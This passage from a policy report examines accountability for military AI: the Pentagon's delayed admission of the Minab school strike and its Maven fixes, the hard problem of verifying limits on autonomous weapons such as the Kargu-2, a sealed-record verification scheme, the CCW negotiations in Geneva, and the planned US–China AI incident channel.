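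In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon personnel of plans to withhold the inquiry's report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and noted that officials had made no final decision about timing (the Straits Times ran the story as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). By then the public account was months behind what officials knew. President Trump had initially tried to blame Iran, according to Common Dreams.

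| Date in 2026 | Inside the government | In public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Some Pentagon personnel know within hours that the US is responsible | | Los Angeles Times |
| March | A preliminary assessment finds the US at fault, and a formal investigation begins | Trump blames Iran, then says he does not know enough; Hegseth says "we're still investigating" | The Public's Radio, Common Dreams, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
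| May | The investigation continues | Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promises Congress transparency | Los Angeles Times |
| Around the start of July | Central Command reviews the findings | Trump says "I don't think it was us" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 14 July | | Trump doubts that anybody will ever be able to say what happened | Los Angeles Times |
| September | Officials say the report has been all but complete for several months | The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation | Los Angeles Times |
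| Mid-October | Hegseth's advisers plan to hold the report past the elections | The Pentagon has "no updates to announce" | The Straits Times |

Accounts differ on how much the military knew on the first day. Bloomberg's sources say some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. An official told the AP that the military knew it had struck the area but needed time to verify Iran's claim that the missiles had hit a school. Both accounts may be true, since a missile crew's records would show where the Tomahawks went, but staff with an old database entry would still have thought a naval base was there.

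Early knowledge of the mistake in the Pentagon does not prove that Trump was lying when he blamed Iran. A senior administration official would not say when the White House had learned of it. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for what Trump said in the summer, when he claimed that he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to suggest that the United States was responsible. News organisations had been reporting the preliminary finding since March.

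Cooper came closest to an admission. He testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. The word links the two events in time and place, but not as cause and effect.

More than two weeks after the elections, Congress and the public apparently still had no answer about why the school was attacked. The Atlantic wrote this on 22 November, according to Al-Manar's *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations*. Al-Manar is the television channel of Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, so its summary needs some caution, but it agrees with the Pentagon's own statements up to October.

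Without an early American admission, Iran's government promoted its own account. It organised a mass funeral, and a Minab resident told the AP that parents had to attend. The Iranian team negotiating a pause in the war called itself "Minab 168". An early admission would not have prevented this, but it would have made it harder for Iran to present the United States as both guilty and dishonest.

### Praise for the tools, silence about the strike

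The US military talked readily about AI in the same weeks. On 5 March Capt. Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He declined to name the tools, according to Jewish World Review, which carries the interview. On 9 March Feinberg ordered that Maven become a formal, long-term Pentagon programme, according to CSIS. Two days later, Cooper said that AI systems did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) presents his remarks alongside a count of 5,500 strikes in 11 days.

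On the day of Cooper's remarks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that his command had declined to discuss AI's role in the school strike because the investigation was pending. In April the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A government may reasonably refuse to discuss a pending inquiry, but if it praises a system's speed in the meantime, the public hears only the favourable evidence.

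The published count of 5,500 strikes also shows how fast the force worked, but not how many targets were correctly labelled in the database. The school would have counted as one of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

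Cooper also said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. The US military, like the IDF with Lavender, would therefore have found it hard to blame Maven for the strike on the school.

### Why the Pentagon stayed silent

Some of the early delay came from the military's difficulty in finding out what had happened. It had to confirm that its missiles had hit a school, find a note in an unconnected system, and work out why nobody had updated the main database. Investigators were still examining that last question in September, but they did not need the answer to say that the missiles were American. The military also contributed to its own lack of information by delaying an intelligence review tied to the strike, CNN reported in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. None of the published accounts suggests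 that investigators had trouble interpreting an AI model, so the "black box" problem probably played little part.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding details of the full report, but not silence about who fired the missiles. The details might show how rarely the United States refreshes its target lists, which sources it consults and how its databases connect. Iran was still fighting in November and could have used this information, for instance by moving units into buildings that the Americans list as civilian. Iran would have learned nothing new from an admission of responsibility, however. The Intercept (2026) reported that by 11 March the investigative group Bellingcat had identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.

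The Pentagon could also have released a redacted version. Army investigators produced a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages on an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, and officers briefed at least three of the families in mid-November. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* notes that the Army has not made this report public either. The Kuwait report shows that a redacted account was possible, but also that the Pentagon was slow to publish reports from this war even when Iran was responsible for the deaths.

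The evidence that legal concerns delayed the report is circumstantial. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime, and the UN finding in September increased the legal risk. The 2019 note supports the explanation that the strike was an honest mistake, because the people choosing targets apparently never saw it. But it also shows that the United States had the information it needed and failed to use it, which would give lawyers good reason to worry. Still, no official has told reporters that legal advice delayed the report, and the silence began long before the UN mission reached its conclusion.

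The reported plan to wait until after the elections is direct evidence that politics contributed to the silence. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vice President JD Vance later acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican defeats. Trump's own statements were another obstacle, since any official who accepted responsibility would have had to contradict him. But the elections cannot fully explain the silence, because it began eight months before them and no report quickly followed them.

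An earlier American mistake suggests that the political leadership mattered more than secrecy or the law. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. The Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, though it also had secrets to protect and faced legal questions. The Kabul strike involved one drone and one target, and the Afghan war was ending, whereas the Iran war had just begun, so investigating Minab could well have taken longer. That would justify waiting a few months for a full explanation, but not denying responsibility in July.

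### Repairs without an admission

While the government avoided saying that its missiles had hit the school, the military was fixing the process that had led to the strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened the reviews of planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

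Palantir built the function that some staff had wrongly believed Maven already had. To make the repair, engineers and officers only had to agree on what had gone wrong, not on who was to blame, whereas an admission required political leaders to withdraw what they had said. The repair went better than in 2003, when the F/A-18 was lost before anyone had fixed the problems behind the loss of the Tornado.

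Even after the changes, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it. Some defence officials and outside experts fear that old intelligence could lead to another such strike. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, but none of the reports mentions restoring the staff that Hegseth cut.

Better software could also make reviewers less careful. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets have stale entries and that human reviewers used to catch half of them, leaving 2.5 on average. If Maven now catches 80% first and the reviewers stay as careful as before, 0.5 would remain. If the reviewers stop checking because they trust Maven, 1 would remain, which is still an improvement. But if Maven catches only 30% and the reviewers stop checking, 3.5 would remain, which is worse than the original 2.5. The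 real catch rate is not public.

The repairs do little to reassure people outside the US military. Iran cannot inspect Maven, and neither can allies that use their own versions of it or rely on American targeting. If Central Command published how many outdated entries its new checks had found, outsiders could judge how common the Minab error was. The figure might also show that US forces had struck other targets using equally old information. Cooper told Congress in the spring that his command was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties outside Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026), even though a missile had killed 21 people at a gym in the town of Lamerd two hours after the school was hit.

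## A drone in Libya and the problem of verifying limits on autonomous weapons

Nobody seriously disputed that people had approved the strike at Minab, but after fighting in Libya in 2020, outsiders could not establish whether people had approved the drone strikes there. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, a group of independent investigators, described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. Headlines such as The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* followed. A treaty that requires a person to choose the target will be very hard to enforce if nobody can tell afterwards whether a person or a program chose it.

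### What the panel claimed

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's account of how Libyan government-affiliated forces broke out of Tripoli and drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. According to the panel, retreating troops and supply convoys were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without any connection to the operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

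The "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and remotely piloted drones could have done all of them. A later sentence from the panel, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, suggests that autonomous weapons were also used, because it describes "continual harassment" by both armed drones and autonomous weapons. But the finding took up little space in a 548-page document. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

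The panel also described how soldiers had programmed the weapons, not how a particular attack unfolded. An operator might have watched the video and approved the attack. He might have marked a truck on his screen and let the drone follow it after the link dropped. Or he might have sent the drone to an area with instructions to attack anything its software recognised as a truck. Only in the last case would the drone have acted as an autonomous weapon.

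That last option made military sense. According to a longer extract in the AI Incident Database, electronic jamming had disabled Haftar's own drones, and a munition that needs no link is much harder to jam. This makes autonomous use plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

STM has described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets, so this case, unlike the Patriot errors of 2003, may involve AI in the narrow sense. The company responded to the controversy by saying an operator is required. Both statements could be true, since software might recognise a truck while a person still has to approve the attack. But STM had a commercial reason to advertise its software and later had a reputational reason to stress the operator's role. We can learn little from either statement about what soldiers did in Libya.

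Wreckage would not show whether an operator controlled the attack, either. At Minab, the type of missile identified the attacker. Identifying a Kargu-2 shows who made it, but not how it was operating if the same aircraft can attack both under an operator's control and on its own. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that some weapons already find and track targets and wait only for a "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

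An investigator would therefore find the same camera, processor and warhead in both cases. A surviving memory chip might show that the drone had an autonomous mode, but not necessarily that anyone had turned it on. A log of the operator's commands would be much better evidence, but the only copy would probably be in the attacking side's ground station.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A government could try to prevent such disputes by letting foreign inspectors examine its drones and their software. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide.

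Arming is expensive, so two rivals would usually be better off with the same balance of power and fewer weapons. The standard explanation is that they don't agree to this because each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect everything, but the inspectors would also learn how to attack what they see.

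In their model, one state might secretly arm while the other watches. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that it deters it, which sets a minimum chance of detection. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement, and this sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspected agreement is possible.

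The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If we ignore the discounting of future gains and losses, a state complies when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost of trying to cheat, *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds before the rival reacts, and *G* is the gain if it does. *S* is what the cheater loses when the agreement collapses. The agreement collapses if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the rival detects a failed attempt. *τ* is the probability of that detection.

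An example with invented numbers shows why software is a problem. Let *G* be 50 and *S* be 20. For a battleship, which is expensive and takes years to build, suppose *k* is 3 and *λ* is 0.15. The rival then needs only a 9% chance of detecting the attempt. For a hidden software mode, suppose *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.4. The rival then needs a 92% chance, which it could hardly achieve without inspectors.

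Gubrud and Altmann would probably object to the second set of numbers for the most dangerous weapons. They argue that a powerful autonomous weapon, such as a swarm that attacks warships, would need extensive testing with the autonomy switched on, and that a large test programme is hard to hide. Their argument seems right for a new kind of swarm but less so for a small drone that already has both modes.

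Iraq shows how badly the two requirements can conflict. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding his weapons programmes and protecting him personally. Inspectors who questioned its staff could have confirmed that the programmes were over, but they would also have learned how to get past his bodyguards. The United States was covertly helping his opponents at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

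Other governments have sometimes avoided this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators devised narrower inspections. One idea was a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

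These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and domestic politics could also explain some of the refusals. They reply that domestic opponents of arms control are influential mainly because inspections really are dangerous. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network, the book argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

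### Whether AI software can be inspected

Software worsens the conflict between detection and secrecy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look reveals secrets about many other things when the technology is widely used.

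| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Intercontinental missiles since 1970: agreements, some with inspections | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites, recent drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell there in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the US Space Shuttle as a weapon. American officials could not find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless, and they thought inspections of their satellites would expose too much. Nuclear plants are also hard to classify, but inspectors who visit one learn little about the rest of a country's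 armed forces.

The authors expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. This is an extrapolation, because they included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is what AI usually does. They acknowledge that including such technologies would have appeared to strengthen their case, but partly for the wrong reason, since states often had little to gain from limiting these technologies.

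Their distinction between military and civilian versions also differs somewhat from the one a treaty on autonomous weapons needs, which is whether a person or the software picks the targets. A Kargu-2 carrying a warhead is plainly a weapon, but an inspector could stand next to it without learning which of the two picks its targets.

Inspectors would learn more if they could read the software, but they might pass what they learned to their governments. Those governments could find out which vehicles the drone recognises, how certain an identification must be before it attacks, and perhaps how to disguise a tank so that the drone doesn't detect it. If other weapons use the same software, the inspectors would learn about those as well. The assurance would also be short-lived. The X-62A's engineers uploaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and a drone crew could do the same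 after an inspection. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option.

Better surveillance might not help much in verifying limits on autonomous weapons. Coe and Vaynman say spy satellites made the first limits on intercontinental missiles possible in the 1970s, after talks had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise a change in the missiles themselves. Armies had begun to put them in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so the two had become easy to tell apart. If that change mattered more than the satellites, sharper cameras will do little to verify a software setting that changes nothing visible.

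### Sealing a record of each attack

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Ten years earlier, Gubrud and Altmann sketched how this might work for a treaty banning autonomous attacks. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours such a ban.

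Their scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but changing a single bit of the file produces a different one, and there is no practical way to make a second file that matches. The scheme has seven steps:

1. States register their remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation. Each control console has a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, and the weapon can carry one too.
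2. The operator and the responsible commander each need a physical key, which holds a code for that person's identity.
3. The console records what the operator sees and what commands he gives, along with video of his hands on the controls.
4. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the stretch of data that leads up to the order and includes it. The state keeps this file, and the glass box stores only the file's hash and the time.
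5. The weapon's glass box records when the weapon fires. Immediately after the attack, it receives the console's hash and time stamp over the radio link.
6. Inspectors visit from time to time to check the glass boxes and copy the hashes and times.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the treaty organisation asks the state for the file and recomputes the hash.

If the hash matches, the state has not altered the file since the attack. The two clocks also show whether an order came before a shot. An order at 14:03:25 could not have caused a shot at 14:03:20.

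This would have been useful after the loss of Flight 655, when Iran had to take the US Navy's word that nobody had edited the Aegis tapes. If an outside body had held a hash of the tapes from the day of the shootdown, Iran could have had them checked for edits, though it still would not have learned why the crew made its mistake.

### What could be faked or left out

A hash can reveal only changes made after the glass box seals a file. A state could still let a drone attack on its own while software at the console triggers the "engage" command and feeds the recorder a fake video of an operator's hands. Video generators have made this easier than it was in 2013. But the forger would need the fake ready at the time of the attack, before knowing what witnesses or foreign satellites had seen, and the fake would have to match the sensor data that the weapon had sealed separately.

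As with State A's records, the value of a sealed file depends on how often an honest state can produce one. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a rival starts with a 40% suspicion that a drone attacked autonomously. If honest states can produce a matching record 95% of the time and dishonest ones 5% of the time, a matching record lowers the suspicion to 3% and a missing record raises it to 93%. But if jamming and battle damage leave honest states with a complete record only half the time, a missing record raises the suspicion only to 56%. The scheme would therefore probably work better in a border incident than in a long war.

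Gubrud and Altmann's scheme suits a large drone that fires a missile and flies home, but it would work particularly badly for the Kargu-2. In step 5, the weapon receives the hash after the attack, but a loitering munition blows itself up when it attacks. If it has no radio link, it cannot receive the hash beforehand either. The console's record would survive, but no record on the weapon would confirm that the console had controlled it.

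A state could also keep some consoles and weapons off the register. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That is reasonable for a fleet of autonomous bombers. But inspections and intelligence would not help much with a few dozen small drones in a civil war, where one side may belong to no treaty and the country that supplied the drones may deny it.

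Even a genuine record might show very little human judgement. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A video of a hand pressing a button does not show whether the commander did this. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have produced records of human approval too. A file covering several minutes might reveal such haste, but one covering only the last ten seconds would not.

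The scheme also gives a state a reason to conceal a weapon's malfunction. In the example of the undersea vehicles that sank two warships without orders, the absence of a sealed order would support State A's claim that nobody had intended the attack, but it would also prove that State A had broken the treaty. State A would have to choose between admitting a violation and leaving its rival to suspect a planned attack. A treaty could reduce this problem by treating promptly reported malfunctions more leniently than concealed ones.

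### What the records would give away

Someone who stole the database of hashes could use the time stamps stored with them to count a state's attacks, see when they peaked, and perhaps work out when its crews change shifts. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. Registering and inspecting the weapons would reveal more, since inspectors have to know how many there are and where to find them, which a rival would very much like to know in wartime.

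The organisation that holds the data could promise to keep it secret. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state was complying. In practice, both sides have to trust the monitor, and the history of inspections in Iraq gives them reason not to.

Opening a record after an incident would reveal the most, because the file might show how sharp the drone's camera is and how its operators identify a target. Gubrud and Altmann want the state to be able to disclose only selected details, but if the whole file has a single hash, the organisation can't check that hash without the whole file. Engineers could solve this by hashing the video, the commands and the times separately, then sealing the list of hashes. They would also have to add a random number to short entries before hashing them, or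 someone could hash every plausible command, such as "engage target 3", until one matched.

With these changes, a state could prove that an order existed without showing the camera footage. That might be enough to establish that a person was in control, but it would not explain to another government why the operator attacked its ship.

### Limits on things that are visible

Governments could avoid much of this by limiting things that outsiders can see. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the simplest rule to check. Gubrud and Altmann think on-site inspections could verify it easily, because most such vehicles have no room for a pilot. But the ban would also cover remotely piloted drones, which many armed forces now depend on.

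| Rule | How others could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No armed vehicles without a crew | Look for a cockpit or crew quarters | Vehicles that can operate with or without a crew |
| A cap on the number or size of armed drones | Satellites and counts at bases | Small drones in storage, and who picks the targets |
| No armed uncrewed vessels in a given strait | Radar and patrols | Everything outside the strait |
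| A human order for every attack, with sealed records | Hashes, and the file after an incident | Unregistered weapons and careless approval |
| National rules without inspection | Whatever the government publishes | Almost everything else |

Limits on location have worked for other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe how inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt confined inspections to certain zones. If State A had agreed to a similar rule keeping its armed undersea vehicles out of waters that foreign ships may cross, the software's mistake might not have sunk the two warships. But underwater vehicles are hard to detect, so the rule would be easier to verify for surface boats.

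Such limits do not address the main objection to autonomous weapons, which is that software decides whom to attack. But they might reduce accidents, and a state could accept them without showing anyone its code.

National rules are even easier to agree on. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. These are weak precedents, because armies lose little by giving up such weapons, whereas Gubrud and Altmann think some autonomous weapons could be very valuable. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely on national reports and on a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations. Monitors can find a mine in a field, but searching a field won't reveal whether a weapon has an autonomous software mode.

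A national rule can also be too vague for anyone to say whether a state has broken it. The US directive that Gubrud and Altmann examined requires a human operator to "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. They ask whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go" when the system shows only one. Voluntary steps such as hotlines may help after an accident, but they do not clarify what counts as selecting a target.

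### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. The parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the result would be legally binding.

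The experts first had to define the weapons. Their draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because of the word "can", a drone like the Kargu-2 would seem to fit the definition if it has an autonomous mode, even if an operator approves every attack. Other states would need to know what is in the software to enforce a ban on possessing such weapons, and they would need evidence about each attack to enforce a ban on certain uses. In ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the definition in a later draft workable and urged governments not to weaken it.

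The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report the following week at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report includes a definition, a statement that the laws of war apply, and a requirement for human judgement and control. Under the report, states should also take measures to reduce risks, make sure people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and assign responsibility.

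He did not mention verification. His summary was short, so the agreed text may still cover it, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when governments announced it. But everything he listed is something a state would do for itself. A requirement to understand a weapon's effects could reduce inward opacity and might help a government explain an accident, but it would not give a rival anything to inspect.

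Earlier in the year, some participants had noticed that the draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability that governments had previously agreed on, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Traceability would be especially useful after a disputed attack because it allows people to reconstruct how the system reached its result. In September, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but its delegate did not say which ones.

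The review conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026, after negotiators argued through the night over a few words. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, however, and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

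Fewer states supported new rules when doing so required a larger commitment. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. At the conference, about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

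InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now think governments should prepare for talks outside the CCW. A smaller group of countries could agree on stricter rules and might try out sealed records among its members. But those rules would not bind countries that did not join, and the states most opposed to a binding treaty include some of the largest arms producers.

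A verification scheme within the CCW would have to overcome Russia's position as well as the technical problems. Russia told the September meeting that human control over these weapons is important, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. If the new instrument allows this, a state accused of an autonomous attack could answer that it had followed its own rules, and other governments would have no agreed standard for judging the claim.

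## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A government can quickly warn a rival that one of its weapons has gone wrong without revealing how the weapon chooses targets. In late September 2026, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The agreement is a confidence-building measure and does not limit either country's AI. When Xi and Donald Trump met again eight weeks later, officials had not yet settled how the channel would work.

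### Two texts, two names

Each government published its own summary. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items in nearly the same words, but refers to AI throughout. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side.

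Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording".

This probably makes little difference for now, because American officials use SI to mean the whole technology. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and a target-recognition program on a small drone doesn't meet that definition. An official who didn't want to report such a drone's mistake could use the American wording as a reason.

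China's list also includes, outside the eight numbered points, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) likewise treated the AI channel and the military work as separate.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

According to War on the Rocks (2026), American officials proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the summit. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

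He described the channel again in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. The wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Bessent expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the warnings are supposed to be prompt.

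Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials would work out the channel's details in the coming days. The governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). At the time of the summit, they had agreed to build a channel, but there was no sign that an officer could use it to send an urgent message.

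According to the American account, the meeting also produced an unwritten understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would let software fire a single missile on its own if nobody considered that a major operation.

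China's account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi may have agreed to more in their conversation, but the published sentence doesn't mention military decisions, so a Chinese official could repeat it truthfully while rejecting Bessent's description.

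In 2024 the two countries made a clearer statement, agreeing on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covered one kind of weapon and one decision, so each side could tell what the other had promised. "Involved" could describe almost any human role, including the roles people played in the shooting down of Flight 655, the approval of names from Lavender and the strike on Minab.

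### Who would answer, and about what

Neither text names an office that would send or receive the messages. Trade negotiators run the AI dialogue. Bessent and He led the September round, and China's commerce ministry described it as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A finance or commerce official would be a reasonable contact for an incident involving a rogue trading program. But if a drone hit a warship, that official would have to find someone in the armed forces who knew what had happened, and then get permission to share it.

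The channel does not exclude military AI. The American proposal referred to national security incidents, and an autonomous vessel opening fire would surely be one. But no published text contains a commitment to report weapons errors, and the separate military memorandum suggests that at least Beijing expects such matters to be handled elsewhere.

Work on that memorandum has been slow. Kommersant's *SCMP*, which relays a report from the South China Morning Post, attributes the delay to disagreement between the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over what it should cover. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* identifies the Chinese representative as a senior colonel and deputy director of a regional bureau. Officers at that level can prepare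 a procedure, but they could hardly decide during a crisis what their governments should admit.

"Incident" has no published definition either. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent spoke of serious incidents, and the United Daily News account of the September talks refers to major emergencies, so the threshold may be higher than the official texts suggest.

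Defining incidents by their cause would make the channel hard to use in the first hour, when it matters most, because officers may not yet know whether software, a faulty sensor or a person was to blame. India first blamed its missile launch on a technical malfunction, and later on its own officers. A government might also avoid a line reserved for AI, because using it would amount to blaming AI before anyone had checked. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, blaming AI made experts more inclined to think retaliation was justified.

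The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better rule in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The word "unexplained" lets a government call before it knows the cause. A similar rule for AI could cover any dangerous act by an uncrewed vehicle or software agent that its government did not order or cannot yet explain. It would not cover an act that people ordered because of a chatbot's mistake, like the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship.

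### What the Cold War channels did

The 1963 hotline linked Washington and Moscow by teletype, a machine that prints messages sent over a wire. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, letters between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. Operators at both ends tested the line every hour, so they would have noticed a failure quickly.

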